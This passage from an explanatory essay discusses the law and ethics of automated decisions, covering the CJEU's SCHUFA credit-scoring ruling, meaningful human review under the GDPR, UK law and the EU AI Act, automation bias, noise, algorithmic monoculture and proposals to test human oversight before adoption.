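The 2023 judgment is usually called SCHUFA, after a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. OQ complained to the regional data protection authority, which rejected her complaint. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

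The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The word "decision" is broad enough to include a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected applicants significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when the score is too low, a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of its method, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Organisations could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between two companies. The judgment makes this harder, much as the American ruling on the humanities grants held officials responsible for labels they had copied from ChatGPT. SCHUFA can still produce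 credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provides a valid one.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, notes that the CJEU's ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. A score that lenders treat as one consideration among many might not be a decision, and the court set no percentage at which it becomes one. It also matters which percentage is measured. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with low scores. It refuses 196 of those 200, and 300 of the other 800 because of their income. Its decisions match the score in 696 cases, or about 70 per cent, which suggests a good deal of independent judgement. But it refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores, and that is the figure that matters under the court's reasoning.

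The bank could reply that its staff read all 196 files carefully and agreed with the score each time. The figures can't rule this out, just as a low override rate can't show whether officials are checking. But OQ would still have needed an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. The judgment is therefore more convincing as a rule about who must give an explanation than as a test of whether a person considered the case.

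### When human involvement is meaningful

An organisation in the EU can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's output. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the Dutch authority also expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. Poland's job-centre clerks, who had mostly the same facts as the software, would have struggled to meet that standard.

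The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers may specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of case count as having such involvement. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

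In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that someone who understands the system's limitations should review each decision before it takes effect and should have the authority to change it. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases still have no human involvement. Designing the system or merely entering the data doesn't count as human involvement either.

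Employers who use automated recruitment tools often don't meet this standard. Most of those the ICO spoke to for *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers with a red, amber or green score. The manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, while the successful candidates get a human decision.

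This behaviour is understandable given the workload. If the tool marks 300 candidates red, reading each application for five minutes takes 25 hours, while glancing at each for ten seconds takes 50 minutes. The employer bought the tool to save that time. The ICO accepts that employers may choose full automation instead, as long as they apply the safeguards. That could leave candidates better off than a token review, because an employer who openly automates must tell them so and let them contest the result. An employer who wrongly believes that a manager is making the decisions may do neither.

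The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, is more doubtful about human review. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. The EDPS advises treating a system as though it ran on its own if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests limiting each reviewer's workload, recording all overrides, and having two people independently review high-stakes decisions. The checklist also recommends that institutions test staff without the system and insert deliberate errors where this harms nobody.

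Deliberate errors are especially useful because the institution knows which outputs are wrong and can count how many its reviewers catch. For contested labels, the institution can use them to test whether reviewers catch a label that breaks the codebook, but not whether reviewers would notice that the codebook's definition is unfair.

Much of this guidance does not bind anyone yet. The EDPS offers its checklist for self-assessment, not as a compliance test. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). But courts will have to take the planned statutory code into account.

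Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed an amendment, which the digital rights group EDRi (2026) criticises for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise draft from the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states settled their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

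### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and bans some uses. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that scores people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. A welfare office that withheld housing support because software rated someone's social media posts as untrustworthy would probably break this rule.

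The Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's political opinions, religion, race or sexual orientation, with a narrow exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric data. Adding a human reviewer would not make a banned use lawful. The ban doesn't cover inferring someone's politics from the text of their posts, because text is not biometric data.

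Other uses are lawful but "high-risk". The list includes AI that helps decide who gets public benefits, credit, jobs or asylum, and AI that helps police assess whether someone is likely to become a victim of crime. Spain's VioGén seems to fit that last description, if its formula counts as AI. The Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so it might not have applied to the Polish points formula. Content moderation is not on the list.

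Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls "automation bias". *Better together*, a legal analysis of the article, says the duty to respond to anomalies could cover unfair outputs. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two people must generally verify the match before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

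It is useful for a law to name automation bias, but making people aware of the bias does little to prevent it. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, training that explained both kinds of error left errors of omission unchanged. The AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly finds that both laws neglect the quality of oversight.

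Another provision, which covers most of the listed systems, may help people more directly. Someone seriously affected by a decision that relies on one of these systems can ask for an explanation of the AI's role, even if a person made the final decision. Article 22 has no equivalent right for decisions with meaningful human involvement.

The high-risk duties, including Article 14, don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 7 May to amend the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety rules.

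### Accountability, reasons and appeals

One argument for requiring a human decision is that somebody must answer for it. An official can explain a refusal to a court, apologise or lose their job, and software can do none of these things. But naming a reviewer doesn't ensure that the right person is held responsible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Accountability therefore depends more on a responsible institution, and perhaps a named manager, than on having a person approve each case.

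People are also owed reasons for a decision and a way to appeal it. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Human oversight of automated decisions* (2025), a resolution by data protection authorities, lists contestability and explainability among the benefits of meaningful oversight. A person who hears an appeal can consider facts that the form had no place for, such as the homelessness that Polish clerks had to record as something else. When the category itself is contested, a claimant may accept every fact and dispute the definition. A reviewer who can only check whether the software applied its rules correctly would have to reject that appeal, so somebody must also have the power to change the rules.

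### Consent to political authority

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that accurate decisions with good explanations may still lack legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms make or heavily shape public decisions. He builds on David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund argues that even if some people do know best, others can reasonably refuse to accept that as a reason to obey them. For Danaher, public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the procedure and understand it. They cannot do this when an algorithm is too complex to follow, however good its results are. He doubts that adding human reviewers would solve the problem, since they may not understand the algorithm either.

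Danaher's argument explains why accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a person must review every case. Voters could approve a simple, published formula through their parliament, which would give them more say over it than they have over a clerk's private idea of a good attitude. The argument is strongest against a model that defines a contested category in a way nobody has chosen and nobody can state.

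AI companies have begun to argue about this too. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while the heads of OpenAI and Meta's AI division argued for keeping people in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

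### One model used everywhere

People make different mistakes, whereas a single model tends to repeat the same one. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 of the same 100 reliable applicants. If they all use the same model, the same 10 people can't borrow from any of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a particular applicant is one in ten billion. The lenders make 100 wrong refusals in both cases, but when their errors are independent, almost every reliable applicant can get a loan.

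Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rule is morally wrong when it shuts a person out of a large share of opportunities, though an arbitrary decision by one employer or lender is not necessarily wrong. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can reduce the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than each firm's own method. A shared model also spreads a single definition of a contested label. If every large platform used the same classifier to remove "extremism", a group it labelled extremist would have no large platform to publish on.

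Human review restores variety in decisions only if the reviewers judge independently. Schroeder's crowd workers mostly adopted the model's labels, so ten lenders whose staff see the same score may still refuse the same people. Using different models, or having some staff decide without the score, would address the problem more directly.

### Noise in human judgement

Variety in human judgement also means that similar people get different treatment. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements "noise" in *Noise* (2021). They describe a study in which 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous on whether to impose a prison term in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average.

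The book separates noise from bias, which is the average error, with a standard equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose human judges are on average half a year too harsh, with noise of 3 years. Their mean squared error is 0.25 + 9 = 9.25. An algorithm that always gives sentences that are 2 years too long has no noise, so its mean squared error is only 4, even though its bias is four times as large. Whether that makes it fairer is debatable, because every defendant would serve two extra years, and mean squared error gives no extra weight to errors that all fall on one group.

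Noise can also be reduced without replacing people. Averaging *n* independent judgements divides the noise by the square root of *n*, so a panel of four judges would halve it to 1.5 years. The panel's mean squared error would be 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, which is lower than the algorithm's, but each case would take up four judges' time instead of one's.

Noise is particularly relevant to contested categories because researchers can measure variation without knowing the right answer, by having several people judge the same cases separately. It is harder to decide how much of that variation is unwanted. If two moderators label the same post differently because one is tired, the difference is noise. But they may instead hold different, defensible views of what hate speech is, in which case letting a model decide removes the variation by imposing one view. An institution should choose that view openly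 in a codebook before it counts consistency as an improvement.

The European banking lobby, the EBF, used a similar argument when European regulators were drafting guidance on Article 22. Its position paper *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) said that human decisions are often biased and that automation can make them fairer and more accurate. Banks had an interest in lighter rules, but the point about human bias is sound. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured German applicants even when they worked without AI.

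### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which concludes that no such general right is justified. In his view, a human decision is not generally needed to improve accuracy, let people participate and receive reasons, ensure individual treatment, or prevent wider harm to society. People can be inaccurate, stereotype others and give reasons that don't explain what they did, while a well-designed machine may do better. He would usually prefer an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also address due process, privacy and discrimination.

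A risk score is calibrated if the predicted risks match what happens. For example, of 1,000 people with a predicted 20 per cent risk of missing a loan payment, about 200 should miss one. A lender can check this, and so could a court enforcing Huq's right. His case is therefore strong where the predicted outcome can be observed, especially since most judges in the American bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

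Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision is harder to apply to labels such as "vulnerable" or "extremist", because no later event can confirm them. A model could be perfectly calibrated to moderators' past decisions and still reproduce a definition that half the public rejects. The proposal works for the factual part of such decisions, but somebody must still choose the definition and hear objections to it.

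### Green's proposal to test oversight first

Ben Green objects that requirements for human review can protect bad systems. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight expected of them. An agency that adopts an unreliable risk score can defend it by telling critics that an official always makes the final decision, although the official may catch few of the score's errors. When a serious mistake comes to light, the agency and the software company can both blame the official.

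The EDPS gives an example of oversight without power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after the pandemic had closed schools, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The lower grades were not necessarily all wrong, since teachers may have been generous, but the case shows that an advisory group can do little to protect students if it cannot act on its concerns.

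Green proposes a two-stage process that would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved.

For the first stage, an agency could have officials decide a set of past cases with known outcomes. Suppose officials working alone are right in 70 per cent of cases, the algorithm in 78 per cent, and officials who see its output in 75 per cent. The algorithm helps the officials, but their review makes the result less accurate than the algorithm alone. The agency couldn't cite accuracy to justify the review, and would have to show another benefit, such as smaller disparities between groups. If instead the officials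 with the algorithm reached 83 per cent, the agency would have good evidence that the review improves accuracy.

For a contested category, the agency could instead plant labels that clearly breach the codebook among the software's outputs, then compare how officials label cases with and without the software. If officials follow whichever model's labels they are shown, the agency has no basis for calling their review a safeguard.

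Green's proposal has three weaknesses. Officials may take more care in a trial than they do with 60 people waiting, so an agency would need to repeat the test under normal conditions. Public approval may do little to protect an unpopular minority. The proposal also requires prior proof for new software but not for existing human decisions, which may be noisy and biased. An agency could reduce this imbalance by measuring the current process in the same trial, as in the example above.

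Even so, testing first seems better than assuming that review works, and some official advice now supports this. In its checklist, the EDPS says that developers should fix a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm before it goes into use. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and recommend that some overseers study results across many cases. A reviewer who sees one application at a time can't tell that a model rejects one group twice as often as another, because that requires comparing many decisions, such as a month's worth.

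### Losing the ability to check

Testing a system before adoption can't guarantee that staff will still be able to catch its errors five years later. Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, argues that institutions lose judgement because AI helps them. In a UK government trial with 20,000 civil servants, an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day. Such savings make it tempting to cut junior posts, where people learn the judgement they will need as senior staff. The institution's output stays the same, so managers see no sign of a problem until the system makes a serious mistake and too few people can recognise it. Šucha adds that the AI Act assesses systems one at a time, so it doesn't account for the combined effect of dozens of ordinary ones.

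Šucha argues from how institutions work and does not measure lost skill, but there is some evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

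Šucha's main remedy is a "dependency index". An institution would regularly test its staff without the system and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. He also wants institutions to decide deliberately which tasks AI may take over and which judgements it must never quietly replace.

The gap alone could be misleading. Suppose staff score 85 with the system and 75 without it. A better model could raise the assisted score to 95 and widen the gap from 10 points to 20, although the staff have lost no skill. The gap would also be 20 if the assisted score stayed at 85 and the unassisted score fell to 65, which is the loss that worries Šucha. An institution therefore needs to publish both scores, and the unassisted score is more useful for judging whether its staff could catch the system's errors.

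To test staff on contested labels, the institution would first need to decide what to score. Each year it could give them new cases without the model's labels, and measure how well they follow the codebook on clear cases and whether they can explain their choices on disputed ones. It would also need to have staff label some cases without the model throughout the year, since the test alone would give them little practice.
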